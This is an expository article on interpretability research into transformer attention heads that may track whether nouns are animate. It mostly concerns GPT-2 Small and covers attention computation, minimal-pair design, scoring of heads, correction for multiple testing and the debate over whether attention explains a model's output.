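# Attention heads that respond to whether a noun is animate, and what they show about transformer language models

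## Attention heads and animacy: the background

An attention head is a small component of a transformer, the kind of neural network used in nearly all current language models. It moves information from some words of a text to others. A noun is animate if it names something alive, sentient or able to act on purpose, such as "doctor" or "dog" but not "box" or "street". Researchers have reported heads that behave differently for animate and inanimate nouns. These heads may be responding to something other than animacy, and it is also unclear how much one head can show about the grammar and meaning that a model has learned.

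### From text to prediction

A GPT-type language model takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "The surgeon examined the", a good model gives "patient" a high probability and "of" a very low one. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical weights until these probabilities fit a large body of text. Nobody labels the nouns as animate or inanimate, so anything the model learns about animacy comes from learning to predict tokens.

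*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer's computation as a series of additions. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each token's position has a residual stream, a running total that starts as this vector and that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel, and the feed-forward block, or MLP, then transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix, which yields a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

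An MLP works on one position at a time, so an earlier word can affect a later position only through the attention heads. If a text begins "the doctor that the nurse", the model predicts the next token from the vector at "nurse", and any information about "doctor" in that vector got there through a head. Every component adds its output to the stream, so the logits are also a sum, with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original token. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single head contributes, although the head's term covers only its direct contribution, and later layers also take the head's output as input and may transform it.

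### What a head computes

In a slightly simplified notation, the output of one head at position *i* is

$$
\text{head}(i)=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W_V W_O ,
\qquad
a_{ij}=\operatorname*{softmax}_{j\le i}\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)
$$

Here *x* is the residual stream vector at a position, after a rescaling step not shown in the formula. The four *W*s are matrices learned in training, and *d*<sub>k</sub> is the number of dimensions in each key vector.

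An attention head multiplies the vector at the current position by one matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vector at each position up to and including the current one by a second matrix to get a key. It scores each position by multiplying its key by the query entry by entry and summing the results, so a position scores high when its key matches the query. The head divides the scores by a constant to keep them in a workable range, then applies softmax to turn them into positive weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern. A third matrix turns each position's vector into a value, which is the content the head can copy. The head adds up the values in proportion to their weights, multiplies the total by a fourth matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

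Suppose the input so far is "the man that" and one head, at "that", gives the three positions scores of 0, 2 and 1. Softmax raises *e* to each score and divides by the total, which gives weights of about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. About two thirds of the head's output at "that" therefore comes from the value at "man". A head attends only to positions up to the current one, so at "man" it cannot use the relative clause that follows, but at a word inside the clause it can use "man".

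### Why a model from 2019 is still in use

Much of the work on animacy and attention heads concerns GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 144 heads (12 in each of its 12 layers), a residual stream 768 numbers wide, and about 124 million parameters. Researchers label its heads by layer and position, both counted from zero, so 8.3 is head 3 of layer 8.

The model is far less capable than any in commercial use today, but part of its appeal is that it is small enough for exhaustive searches that would be infeasible in a model with thousands of heads. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They replaced the activations of chosen heads with those from another prompt and counted how often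 the answer changed to match that prompt. They tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads, as well as each of the model's 144 heads alone and all 10,296 pairs. No single head or pair changed the answer often enough to meet their threshold, but a set of three did.

GPT-2 Small is also quick to run and already well studied, a combination that no newer model quite matches. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran 300 prompts through it and recorded its activations in about ten minutes on a laptop, using software and catalogues of internal features that others had already built for the model. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) relies on two circuits (sets of components and connections that account for a given behaviour) that earlier teams had found in GPT-2, one for indirect objects and one for comparing years. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*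 (2026) uses GPT-2 Small for three tasks with published reference circuits, which researchers can use to check a new method.

However, a finding may hold for only one set of trained weights. He and colleagues repeated their search on five other models with GPT-2 Small's architecture, which were trained the same way as each other except for the random seed. All six models solved the task almost perfectly, but GPT-2 Small needed three heads and each of the other five needed only two. A label like 8.3 therefore identifies a head in one particular model, and the head in the same position in another model with the same architecture may do something else.

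### Animacy as a scale

Linguists usually treat animacy as a hierarchy. Gregorio, Gay and colleagues (2025), in *The Cross-linguistic Role of Animacy in Grammar Structures*, define it as the degree to which people perceive a noun's referent as alive and sentient. The simplest scale they give runs from human to animate (chiefly animals) to inanimate, and an extended version puts "I", "we" and "you" above all nouns. Biology does not settle every case. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023) point out in *When Language Models Fall in Love* that a speaker may treat their own dog as more animate than a dog they do not know. They also distinguish the animacy of a type from that of a token, or particular instance. For example, a rock in a fairy tale may talk even though rocks in general are inanimate.

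Some languages build the animacy scale into their grammatical rules. Russian gives animate and inanimate direct objects different forms. In Navajo, the more animate of two nouns must come first. Active transitive verbs in Japanese and Lakota typically require an animate subject. Linguists call these hard constraints, as opposed to soft ones, which are only statistical preferences. Vihman and Nelson (2019), in *Effects of Animacy in Grammar and Cognition*, hold that most languages, if not all, show some effect of animacy, and that a two-way split between animate and inanimate is too coarse to describe these effects.

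Gregorio and colleagues asked whether the hard animacy rules of some languages appear as soft preferences in others. They trained classifiers to label nouns in context as human, animate or inanimate, since a "bat" may be an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They then applied the classifiers to grammatically annotated text in 11 languages, including English, none of which has a hard animacy rule for the properties they measured. Human nouns still came earlier in the clause than inanimate ones in every language. They were also more often plural wherever the language marks number and the data allowed a count, and they more often had a relative clause attached in every language except Chinese.

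In these data, animacy was strongly linked to being an agent, the one who does something to something else, and only weakly to being a subject, although animate nouns are often said to "prefer to be subjects". Human nouns were associated with the agent role whether the agent was the subject of an active verb or appeared in the "by" phrase of a passive. Subjects of passive verbs were about as animate as direct objects, and subjects of intransitive verbs were markedly less animate than agents. Anyone who finds a head that responds differently to "doctor" and "box" will therefore have to ask whether it tracks animacy or how likely a noun is to be an agent.

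The labels are least certain for non-human animates, in the middle of the scale. When native speakers checked samples of the labels, they agreed with the English classifier on 97% of human nouns and all inanimate nouns, but on only 78% of non-human animates. For Dutch, agreement on non-human animates was 38%. People also find plants and microbes hard to place, so the classifier may not be the only cause of the disagreement. Seven of the 11 languages are Indo-European, which weakens any claim that the tendencies are universal.

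### Animacy in English

English nouns take "-s" in the plural but have no ending for animacy, so nothing in the forms of "doctor" and "tractor" shows that only the first is animate. The clues to animacy are in the surrounding words.

The clearest clues to a noun's animacy are selectional restrictions, the limits that a verb or an adjective sets on its nouns. Hanna and colleagues note that only animate entities walk or think, in the ordinary sense of the words. Relative pronouns are another clue, since "who" goes with people and "which" with things, though "that" can go with either. Word order is a weaker clue. Speakers tend to mention animate entities first, even when this requires a passive, and they favour animate nouns as subjects, especially when the subject is the agent. Pronouns also help a little. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, cite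 the example "The dog chased the ball because it was red", in which a reader takes "it" to be the ball.

This makes animacy a hard test for a system that has only text. A child sees that dogs move by themselves and boxes do not, but a model has to infer animacy from the words around a noun. For example, "doctor" turns up before "thinks" and "who", while "box" turns up after "opened". The evidence is noisy, since cars run and markets worry, and no single sentence states the category. In principle, it can still be enough. Hanna and colleagues recall that Jeffrey Elman trained a simple network on an artificial language in 1990, and its internal representations of animate and inanimate nouns fell into separate clusters. Real text proved harder. Punzo and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which animacy was difficult to recover reliably from word embeddings, the fixed vectors that earlier systems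 assigned to words. Transformers do better on behavioural tests, but these tests do not show which components produce the right answers.

### One minimal pair

To isolate one property, linguists and interpretability researchers alike use minimal pairs, two inputs that differ only in the property under test. Li, Cong and Francis (2025), in *Beyond Binary Animacy*, give a suitable one:

- the man that the woman is punching
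- the sandbag that the woman is punching

Only the modified noun, the one the relative clause describes, changes. In the passive versions from the same set, "the man who's being punched by the woman" and "the sandbag that's being punched by the woman", the relative pronoun changes too. A head that behaved differently on those two might be reacting to "who" and "that" rather than to the nouns.

At "that" in the first pair, a head might put a weight of 0.6 on "man" and only 0.2 on "sandbag". Or it might weight the two nouns equally but add a different vector to the residual stream for each. A difference in the added vectors alone is very weak evidence that the head responds to animacy, because "man" and "sandbag" have different vectors themselves, and almost any head that reads them will write something different. The same would be true of "man" and "woman", which are both animate.

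A model can also behave very differently with different inanimate nouns. Moghadasi and Ghaderi varied the object that one person hands to another in the indirect-object task, choosing from eight objects. GPT-2 Small failed on 42 of 45 prompts with "the keys", but on only 19 of 255 with the other seven objects combined. All eight objects were inanimate, so animacy does not explain the difference.

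A head responds to animacy only if its response differs between "man" and "sandbag", and differs in the same direction between "doctor" and "box" and between "dog" and "street". The difference must be smaller or absent between two animate nouns, such as "man" and "doctor", and between two inanimate nouns, such as "box" and "street".

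## How a head's reading or writing can change with animacy

A head that treats "doctor" and "box" differently may be giving them different attention weights, which is a change in reading, or adding different vectors for them, which is a change in writing. A plot of attention weights shows only changes in reading.

Either a head's reading or its writing can change with animacy because different matrices control them. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) note in *Talking Heads* that the query and key matrices control the reading, and the value and output matrices control the writing. Training can make one pair sensitive to animacy but not the other. Each pair also takes in only part of what the residual stream contains. In GPT-2 Small, a head compresses the stream's 768 numbers to 64 before using them, and whatever the compression removes cannot affect the head.

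A head that helps find a likely subject for "thinks" would benefit from reading only animate nouns. If a head instead tracks which noun a modifier describes, it would read that noun whether or not it is animate, and animacy would affect only the content the head copies.

### Keys, queries and values

Suppose that the residual stream vector at a noun has two parts. One part, *b*, is common to all nouns. The other records animacy, and is +*u* for animate nouns and −*u* for inanimate ones. Real vectors also record everything else about the noun, but this simple version shows where animacy can enter. If *q* is the query at the position that does the reading, the noun's score is

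$$
q\cdot(b\,W_K)\;\pm\;q\cdot(u\,W_K)
$$

leaving out the constant that the head divides by. If the common part contributes 1 and the animacy part contributes 2, the noun scores 3 when it is animate and −1 when it is inanimate.

The animacy part of the score depends on both the query and the noun. If *q* · (*u W*<sub>K</sub>) is zero, the head gives animate and inanimate nouns the same score, however clearly they differ in the stream. The query at "thinks" may match the animacy part of the key when the query at "the" does not, so the same head can respond to animacy at only some positions.

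The query can also change between the two sentences of a minimal pair. In "the doctor that" and "the box that", the word "that" is in the same position, so its vector is identical when it enters the first layer. If a first-layer head has a different pattern at "that" in the two sentences, the cause must be the noun's key. In later layers, the query can differ too, because an earlier head may have copied information about the noun to "that". A different query changes the scores of all positions, so attention to the noun can rise or fall because another word's score changed.

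The value works the same way as the key. After the output matrix, the noun's value is *b W*<sub>V</sub>*W*<sub>O</sub> ± *u W*<sub>V</sub>*W*<sub>O</sub>. If the second term is not zero, the head writes different vectors for animate and inanimate nouns even when it gives them equal attention weight.

### Splitting the change in a head's output

When the reading and the writing both change, a little algebra separates them. Let *a*<sub>j</sub> be the head's weight on position *j* in the sentence with the inanimate noun, and let *v*<sub>j</sub> be the vector that the head would write if it gave that position all its weight. The head's output is the sum of *a*<sub>j</sub>*v*<sub>j</sub> over all positions. In the sentence with the animate noun, the weights change by Δ*a*<sub>j</sub> and the values by Δ*v*<sub>j</sub>, and the output changes by

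$$
\Delta o=\sum_j \Delta a_j\,v_j\;+\;\sum_j a_j\,\Delta v_j\;+\;\sum_j \Delta a_j\,\Delta v_j
$$

The first sum applies the change in weights to the old values, and measures the effect of reading differently. The second applies the old weights to the change in values, and measures the effect of writing differently. The third is a cross term, which is zero unless the weight and the value change at the same position. Computing all three requires only the weights and values from the two runs, as long as the two sentences have the same number of tokens.

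In a toy example, a head can read either a noun or a start token, whose score and value are both 0. The head's attention weights must add up to one, so the start token can take the weight when the noun isn't useful to read. Values are vectors, but here a single number represents how far the output points in some useful direction, such as one that raises the logits of verbs like "thinks".

If the noun's attention score is 3 when it is animate and −1 when it is inanimate, softmax gives it a weight of 0.95 or 0.27. With a value of 2 in both cases, the head writes 1.91 or 0.54. If instead the weight is fixed at 0.6 and the value is +2 for an animate noun and −2 for an inanimate one, the head writes +1.2 or −1.2. This difference is larger, but a plot of the attention weights doesn't show it. The last row of the table combines the changing weights with a value that rises from 1 to 3.

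| What changes, from inanimate to animate | Weight on noun | Value of noun | Output | Weights term | Values term | Cross term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 0.27 → 0.95 | 2 → 2 | 0.54 → 1.91 | 1.37 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing only | 0.6 → 0.6 | −2 → +2 | −1.2 → +1.2 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Both | 0.27 → 0.95 | 1 → 3 | 0.27 → 2.86 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 1.37 |

The cross term makes it risky to say what share of an effect is due to attention, because the share depends on which sentence the calculation starts from. In the last row, which starts from the inanimate sentence, the weights term is 0.68 of the total change of 2.59, or about a quarter. Starting from the animate sentence, it is −2.05 of −2.59, or almost four fifths. One remedy is to multiply the change in weights by the average of the old and new values, and the change in values by the average of the old and new weights. This removes the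 cross term and gives the same shares in both directions. In this example, the weights contribute 1.37 and the values 1.22.

A large shift in attention may also leave the head's output unchanged. Other positions lose whatever weight the noun gains. If the noun and the start token had the same value, the head would write the same thing however it divided its weight between them. The weights term is large only when attention moves between positions whose values differ.

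### The animal, the street and the adjective

The best-known picture of attention moving between an animate and an inanimate noun is almost as old as the transformer itself. Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, a Google blog post that introduced the architecture, used this pair of sentences:

- The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired.
- The animal didn't cross the street because it was too wide.

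Readers take "it" to be the animal in the "tired" sentence and the street in the "wide" sentence. A translator into French has to make the same choice, because the French word for "it" depends on the gender of the noun it refers to, and "animal" and "street" have different genders in French. Uszkoreit's English-to-French model translated both sentences correctly, while Google Translate at the time did not. He plotted one head's weights at the word "it", in the step from the fifth to the sixth layer of the encoder (layer 5 if counted from zero). The head gave more weight to "animal" in the "tired" sentence and to "street" in the "wide" sentence. It was one of eight heads in its layer, and the post does not identify it by number.

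In this pair, the adjective changed and the nouns stayed the same. An encoder processes the whole sentence at once, so by the last layer the vector at "it" can contain information from "tired" or "wide", which can change the query. The vectors at "animal" and "street" can also contain that information, which would change their keys. The plot does not distinguish between these two explanations.

A GPT-type model could not produce this picture, because its heads attend only to the current position and earlier ones. The adjective comes after "it", so every head has the same attention pattern at "it" in both sentences. The model can use the adjective to work out what "it" refers to only at the adjective or a later word.

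It is also doubtful that the head was tracking animacy. "Tired" requires an animate subject, but "wide" only requires a subject that has a width. In "The car didn't fit in the garage because it was too wide", the pronoun refers to the car, and with "narrow" it refers to the garage. Both nouns are inanimate, so a head that switched between them would be tracking which noun fits the adjective. Uszkoreit showed only one pair of sentences and did not alter the head to test whether the translation depended on it. His picture shows that attention can change with a sentence's meaning, but it is weak evidence for a head that responds to animacy.

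### Verbs and the nouns that suit them

Merullo and colleagues measured the fit between verbs and nouns more systematically in GPT-2 Small. To find heads that influence head 9.9, which copies earlier words into the model's prediction, they compared the directions each earlier head writes in with the directions 9.9 uses to compute its attention scores. One component of head 8.3 matched more strongly than any component of any other head. In ordinary web text, where 8.3 put at least half its attention weight on one token, that token was often a plausible continuation of the text.

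They then built a controlled test. Each prompt mentions a noun and later a verb, as in "I see the pork. I am eating" or the same text with "drinking". They chose nine verbs, including "cook", "read", "open" and "paint", listed four to six likely objects for each, and counted any other noun as unlikely. Over 84 pairs, head 8.3 gave about 35% of its attention to a likely noun and about 5% to an unlikely one.

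The "pork" example shows a change in reading alone. The noun comes before the verb, so GPT-2 Small computes the same key and value for "pork" whichever verb follows. Only the weight on "pork" can change, and it changes because the verb alters the query.

Head 8.3 distinguished sharply among inanimate nouns, so the difference has nothing to do with animacy as such. The objects were foods, drinks, things to read or watch, instruments and parts of buildings, and "chicken" was on the list as something to cook and eat. If the verbs had been "thank" and "marry", the suitable objects would have been people, and the head's preference for suitable objects might have looked like a preference for animate ones.

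It is much less clear what 8.3 does with the noun it reads. When Merullo and colleagues translated each head's output into the vocabulary, the top word matched the word the head was reading every time for 9.9 and never for 8.3, so 8.3 is not simply copying. They also added a large multiple of 8.3's main output direction to the residual stream to see whether 9.9 would attend more to the word 8.3 was reading. On average, 9.9's attention to that word rose from 9% to 12%, but the effect varied across examples. They suggest that the two heads interact in roughly this way and leave a more rigorous analysis to later work.

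### A head that groups words by category

An informal case study describes a head whose attention depends on what kind of thing a word names, with no verb or adjective involved. *The Self-Hating Attention Head*, the write-up of a short project for a training course called ARENA 5.0, is about head 1.5 of GPT-2 Small. The author looked at the head's patterns in hundreds of sequences and reduced them to three rules:

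- A word attends to other words of the same category, so "cat" attends to "dog" and "horse", and "red" to "blue" and "green".
- A word does not attend to itself, or to other copies of itself in the text.
- If there is no other word of its category in the text, it attends to the start token.

Animals are only one of the categories. The rules also hold for days, months, numbers, names and even verbs, so the head does not separate animate things from inanimate ones. However, a badly chosen minimal pair could make it seem to. Under the three rules, head 1.5 should attend from "horse" to "dog" in "the dog and the horse", but from "box" to the start token in "the dog and the box". The animate and inanimate nouns would then produce the same contrast as in the toy example. Comparing "red and blue" with "red and box" would give the same result, though none of those words is animate.

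Replacing the output of each component before head 1.5 with its average showed that only the token embeddings and MLP0 affected the head's behavior. Removing the information about word position, or the output of the first attention layer, had almost no effect. The head therefore depends on the identity of each word and hardly at all on context. In a fairy tale about a talking rock, it should respond to the word "rock" much as it does in a geology textbook. Because context matters so little, scores for pairs of words could be calculated from the model's weights, without running any text through the model. An algorithm that grouped 3,000 common English tokens by these scores produced groups with related meanings.

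It may seem odd that a head could prefer a similar word to an identical one, since an identical word is as similar as a word can be. The explanation lies in the matrix that combines queries and keys. To a good approximation, the score between words with vectors *x* and *y* is

$$
\text{score}(x,y)=\sum_i \lambda_i\,(p_i\cdot x)(p_i\cdot y)
$$

where each *p*<sub>i</sub> is a direction in the residual stream and each λ<sub>i</sub> is a number that sets how much the direction counts. If λ is positive, two words score higher when they lie on the same side of that direction. If λ is negative, they score lower. For a word compared with itself, the two factors in parentheses are equal, so their product is never below zero and only a negative λ can reduce the score.

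For example, a head could have one direction for being an animal, with λ = 1, and another that separates cats from dogs, with λ = −1. If "cat" is (2, 1) and "dog" is (2, −1), the score between "cat" and "dog" is 4 + 1 = 5, while "cat" scores 4 − 1 = 3 with itself. A word with zeros in both places scores 0 with either. In the real head, 33 of the 64 computed λ values were negative. Shrinking the negative values or reversing their sign made words attend to themselves more and left the grouping by category intact. This result supports the proposed mechanism for how head 1.5 assigns its attention, but it doesn't show what the head contributes to the model's predictions.

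### Similar heads in a larger model

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied heads in Anthropic's commercial model Claude Haiku 3.5. One head attends between places according to whether they belong together. The researchers wrote 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities were in one country when one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the country's own cities.

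They traced this to the head's queries and keys, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In the residual stream, countries were mildly similar to their own cities, at 0.17 on average. After the query and key matrices, the similarity was −0.47, while for cities elsewhere it was close to zero. The matrices thus made the head attend less where the original vectors were similar. Likewise, even if animate and inanimate nouns form distinct clusters in the stream, a particular head may ignore the clusters or attend less to nouns that resemble the current word.

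One example from this head shows how misleading a single swap can be. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head put a weight of 0.87 on the word "a" when reading from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. When they tried the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27. The head did separate Zambia, the country that matches the text, from most other countries, but by much less than the original pair suggested. Uszkoreit's "tired" and "wide" are also a single swap, so we can't tell from them whether a typical pair would show so clear a difference.

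Another head in the same model shows that a head can be unusual in where it reads but not in how it writes. Induction heads continue repeated sequences. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" appears again, the head attends to "B" and raises its probability. In a poem, one such head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not occurred before. The queries and keys matched the vowel sound, and the value side copied the line break, as it would in an ordinary induction head.

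### When the difference is in the writing

Some heads also produce different output depending on which word they read, even when they give each word the same attention. *Antonym Heads Predict Semantic Opposites in Language Models* describes heads, in models of several sizes and architectures, that turn a word into its opposite: "hot" into "cold", "true" into "false", "north" into "south". The author found them by analysing the value and output matrices directly. If such a head gave "north" and "south" equal weight in two otherwise identical sentences, its attention maps would match, but it would push the model's prediction in opposite directions.

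Animacy may often change what a head writes without changing where it attends. Punzo and colleagues found that attention maps looked very similar across an animacy contrast in four models, although their prompts changed the verb rather than the noun. We therefore can't safely conclude from an unchanged attention pattern that a head plays no part in handling animacy.

What one head writes can also change where a later head reads. Merullo and colleagues showed this with the indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 Small has to choose between two names. Head 9.9 copies one of the names, and several earlier heads, including 8.10, steer its attention away from the name that has already occurred twice. They replaced 8.10's output with vectors along a single line in the residual stream, using 100 prompts with the repeated name first and 100 with it second. Moving one way along the line shifted 9.9's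 attention away from whichever name came first, and moving the other way shifted it away from the second, even when that was the wrong choice. The position on the line was enough to redirect 9.9, since nothing 8.10 read from the prompt could influence the result once its output had been replaced.

In that case the earlier head changed the later head's query, but in the text about Zambia an earlier head changed a key. Luger and colleagues wanted to know why a head would attend from the name of a country to a word with as little meaning as "a". They found that an earlier head attended from "a" back to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian non-profit organisation, and wrote information about Zambia into the vector at "a". The later head was responding to that information, which the word "a" does not carry by itself.

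Animacy can change where a head attends or what it writes. Suppose an early head always reads the modified noun with a weight of 0.6 and writes +1.2 at "that" if the noun is animate and −1.2 if it is not. A later head could use this number in its query and attend to different words in the two sentences. Its attention maps would show a clear animacy effect, and a researcher might well call it the animacy head. But the early head, which added the distinction to the vector at "that", would have identical maps for both sentences.

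## How such heads are found and tested

Attention maps can miss a head that matters, so a search has to score each head's output as well as its attention pattern, and test whether the head affects the model's predictions. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace how researchers came to require such tests. Early transformer researchers plotted attention weights and treated the plots as explanations. Several studies then found that attention could change drastically without changing a model's predictions, and researchers began to remove or alter heads and measure the result. Kadem and Zheng still consider the plots useful for generating hypotheses.

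### Collecting the sentences that excite a head

Researchers usually start by running a model on ordinary text and looking at the sentences in which a head's attention is strongest. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, did this for GPT-2 Small with 100,000 sentences from English Wikipedia. For each head, they ranked the sentences by the head's largest attention weight from one token to another.

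In the top sentences for head 11.2, the head attended from a comma to the place name before it, as in "Marietta, Georgia". This probably helps the model predict the state or country that follows. Head 11.10 attended from the end of a noun phrase to its main noun. In "the prospects of Anglo-American assistance in another war with Germany", it attended from "Germany" to "prospects". Vig and Belinkov suggest that this helps the model predict the next word, typically a verb, because the main noun is a good guide to the verb. The noun's animacy helps indicate which verbs are likely, so head 11.10 would be worth examining further in a search for animacy heads.

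Top sentences can mislead because they show a head only at its most extreme. Vig and Belinkov found that most heads responded to several kinds of pattern. They also found that, on average, 57% of attention went to the first token of the sentence, apparently by default when nothing else was relevant, so they left that token out of their analysis.

A description of a head's attention pattern can also be wrong about what causes the pattern. Head 4.11 attends to the previous token, whatever that is. Its attention still matched grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its subject, better than any other head's. 42% of its attention linked grammatically related tokens, which is the same as the chance that two neighbouring tokens in these sentences were related. Similarly, Gregorio and colleagues found that human nouns tend to come early in a clause, so a head that attends to early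 nouns would have many human nouns in its top sentences. To interpret a count of animate nouns, we also need to know how many of the nouns the head could have attended to were animate. Controlled tests are still needed with newer browsing tools, such as Luger and colleagues' HeadVis.

### Pairs that differ only in the noun

Both phrases in a minimal pair, such as "the man that the woman is punching" and "the sandbag that the woman is punching", must have the same number of tokens. GPT-2 has single tokens for common words but splits many rarer ones, so "sandbag" may take up two tokens where "man" takes up one. This shifts every later word by one position and gives the head an extra token to process. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked example for a software library used to study GPT-style models, avoids this problem by using only single-token names, in the same positions,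 in prompts of equal length.

The two nouns should be about equally common and take the same article. The verb matters too, because "the box that the nurse thanked" is odder than "the doctor that the nurse thanked", and head 8.3, which attends to nouns that suit a verb, might well react to the oddity. A researcher can avoid this by choosing verbs that suit both nouns, as "punching" does, or by measuring the head's attention at "that", before the model reaches the verb.

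### Scoring the reading and the writing

Suppose a researcher has *n* pairs. For pair *k*, let *a*<sub>k</sub><sup>+</sup> be the head's weight from "that" to the noun when the noun is animate, and *a*<sub>k</sub><sup>−</sup> the weight when it is inanimate. The selectivity of the head's reading is the average difference:

$$
S_{\text{read}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(a_k^{+}-a_k^{-}\right)
$$

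A head that gives animate nouns 0.30 on average and inanimate nouns 0.22 has a score of 0.08.

Almost any change of noun alters a head's output, so a score for its writing has to measure whether the output changes in the same direction each time. The researcher can take a separate set of pairs, average the output differences, and scale the result to length one to get a direction *d*. The score measures how far the outputs in the main set differ along that direction:

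$$
S_{\text{write}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(o_k^{+}-o_k^{-}\right)\cdot d
$$

The score is high if the head adds the same vector whenever the noun is animate, because the differences then line up. It is close to zero if the head writes only information specific to each noun, because the differences then point in many directions. Some heads write much longer vectors than others, so dividing each head's score by the typical length of its output makes the comparison between heads fairer.

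Both nouns in a control pair belong to the same category, such as "man" and "doctor", so the sign of the difference in attention depends only on which noun is subtracted from the other. The researcher therefore ignores the sign and compares the average size of the differences in control pairs with that in animate-inanimate pairs. If a head's attention typically differs by 0.10 between "man" and "box" and by 0.09 between "man" and "doctor", most of the difference comes from the particular nouns rather than from animacy.

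### Correcting for the number of heads

If researchers tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small at the usual 5% significance threshold, about 7 (0.05 × 144 = 7.2) would pass by chance even if none responded to animacy. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be over 99.9%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here the corrected threshold is 0.05 / 144, or about 0.00035. This keeps the chance of one or more false alarms at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent.

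For example, suppose a hypothetical head has an average reading score of 0.08 over 50 pairs, and the individual differences have a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error is 0.20 / √50, or 0.028, so the score is 2.8 standard errors above zero. A head with no preference would score at least this far from zero in either direction about 0.7% of the time. The head therefore passes the 5% threshold but fails the corrected one, which requires a score about 3.8 standard errors from zero. With the same average and standard deviation, it would need nearly 90 pairs to pass the corrected threshold.

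Scoring both reading and writing doubles the number of tests to 288, and trying several reading positions raises it again. All of these tests count toward the correction for multiple testing, including those that found nothing. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, corrected for about 63 combinations of distance and word type when they replaced words in a text and measured how much worse a model's predictions became. When they repeated the experiment with identical settings, the average effects still varied by up to a factor of two, so the size of an effect can be uncertain even if it passes a threshold strict enough to limit false positives.

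The pairs must also be reasonably independent. Fifty pairs made from only five animate nouns are closer to five observations than to fifty, because anything unusual about one noun affects ten pairs.

### New nouns and new sentence frames

The top head in a search will usually score lower when tested again, because its high score is partly due to chance errors that will not recur with new data. Researchers should therefore choose candidates on one set of pairs and confirm them on another, with new nouns and new sentence frames. If only three heads go through to the second round, the corrected threshold is 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017, which is much easier to meet.

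Testing heads on new sentence frames matters as much as testing them on new nouns, as a study of negation shows. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) looked for heads in GPT-2 Small that handle negation. They used 1,340 pairs of sentence openings, one affirmative and one negated (with "can" and "cannot", for example), and chose the heads using 938 of these pairs. Their score for each pair was a target word's log-probability after the affirmative opening minus its log-probability after the negated one. On the other 402 pairs, removing the chosen heads raised this score, while removing random heads hardly changed it. On xNot360, an outside collection of 360 pairs, removing the chosen heads lowered the score slightly.

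The heads thus had some effect on both sets, but in opposite directions. Al Mofael and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences between their templates and natural text, and they still describe the heads as a negation circuit. They assume that a higher score means weaker sensitivity to negation, which is debatable, since a model that understood "cannot" might well give the target word a lower probability after it. Either way, a test on held-out pairs from the same templates would not have revealed the reversal.

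### Whether attention explains the output

A head that passes all of these tests reliably attends to animate nouns, or writes about them, differently from inanimate ones, but it may still not affect the model's predictions. Researchers have argued since 2019 about how much attention weights alone explain a model's output.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights tell us little about why a model gives its answer. They mainly studied LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, with a single attention layer that weighs the words before the model answers. They reasoned that if attention explained the answer, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights a lot should change the answer.

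Neither was consistently true. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste". When Jain and Wallace substituted weights that favoured "was", the prediction stayed the same. They also measured the correlation between attention and the effect of a tiny change in each word's input, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. It averaged below 0.5 in every task, and only about 0.1 for sorting newsgroup posts into hockey and baseball. Changing the attention did change the answer in some cases, such as when the model identified patients with diabetes from hospital notes, probably by a few telltale words.

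In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had set the alternative attention weights by hand, separately for each text. A trained model uses the same parameters to compute its weights for every text, and there may be no model that would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to give the same answers as the original while attending as differently as possible. This worked, but the models' attention was less extreme than the weights set by hand.

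Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave various sets of weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words, and 0.700 with the imitating model's weights. The original attention therefore contained information about which words matter. The imitating model's weights were much less useful than the original's in three of the four tasks, but worked just as well in the fourth, which involved anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter set aside two news tasks because a model with equal attention to every word did almost as well as one with learned attention, so those tasks could not settle the question.

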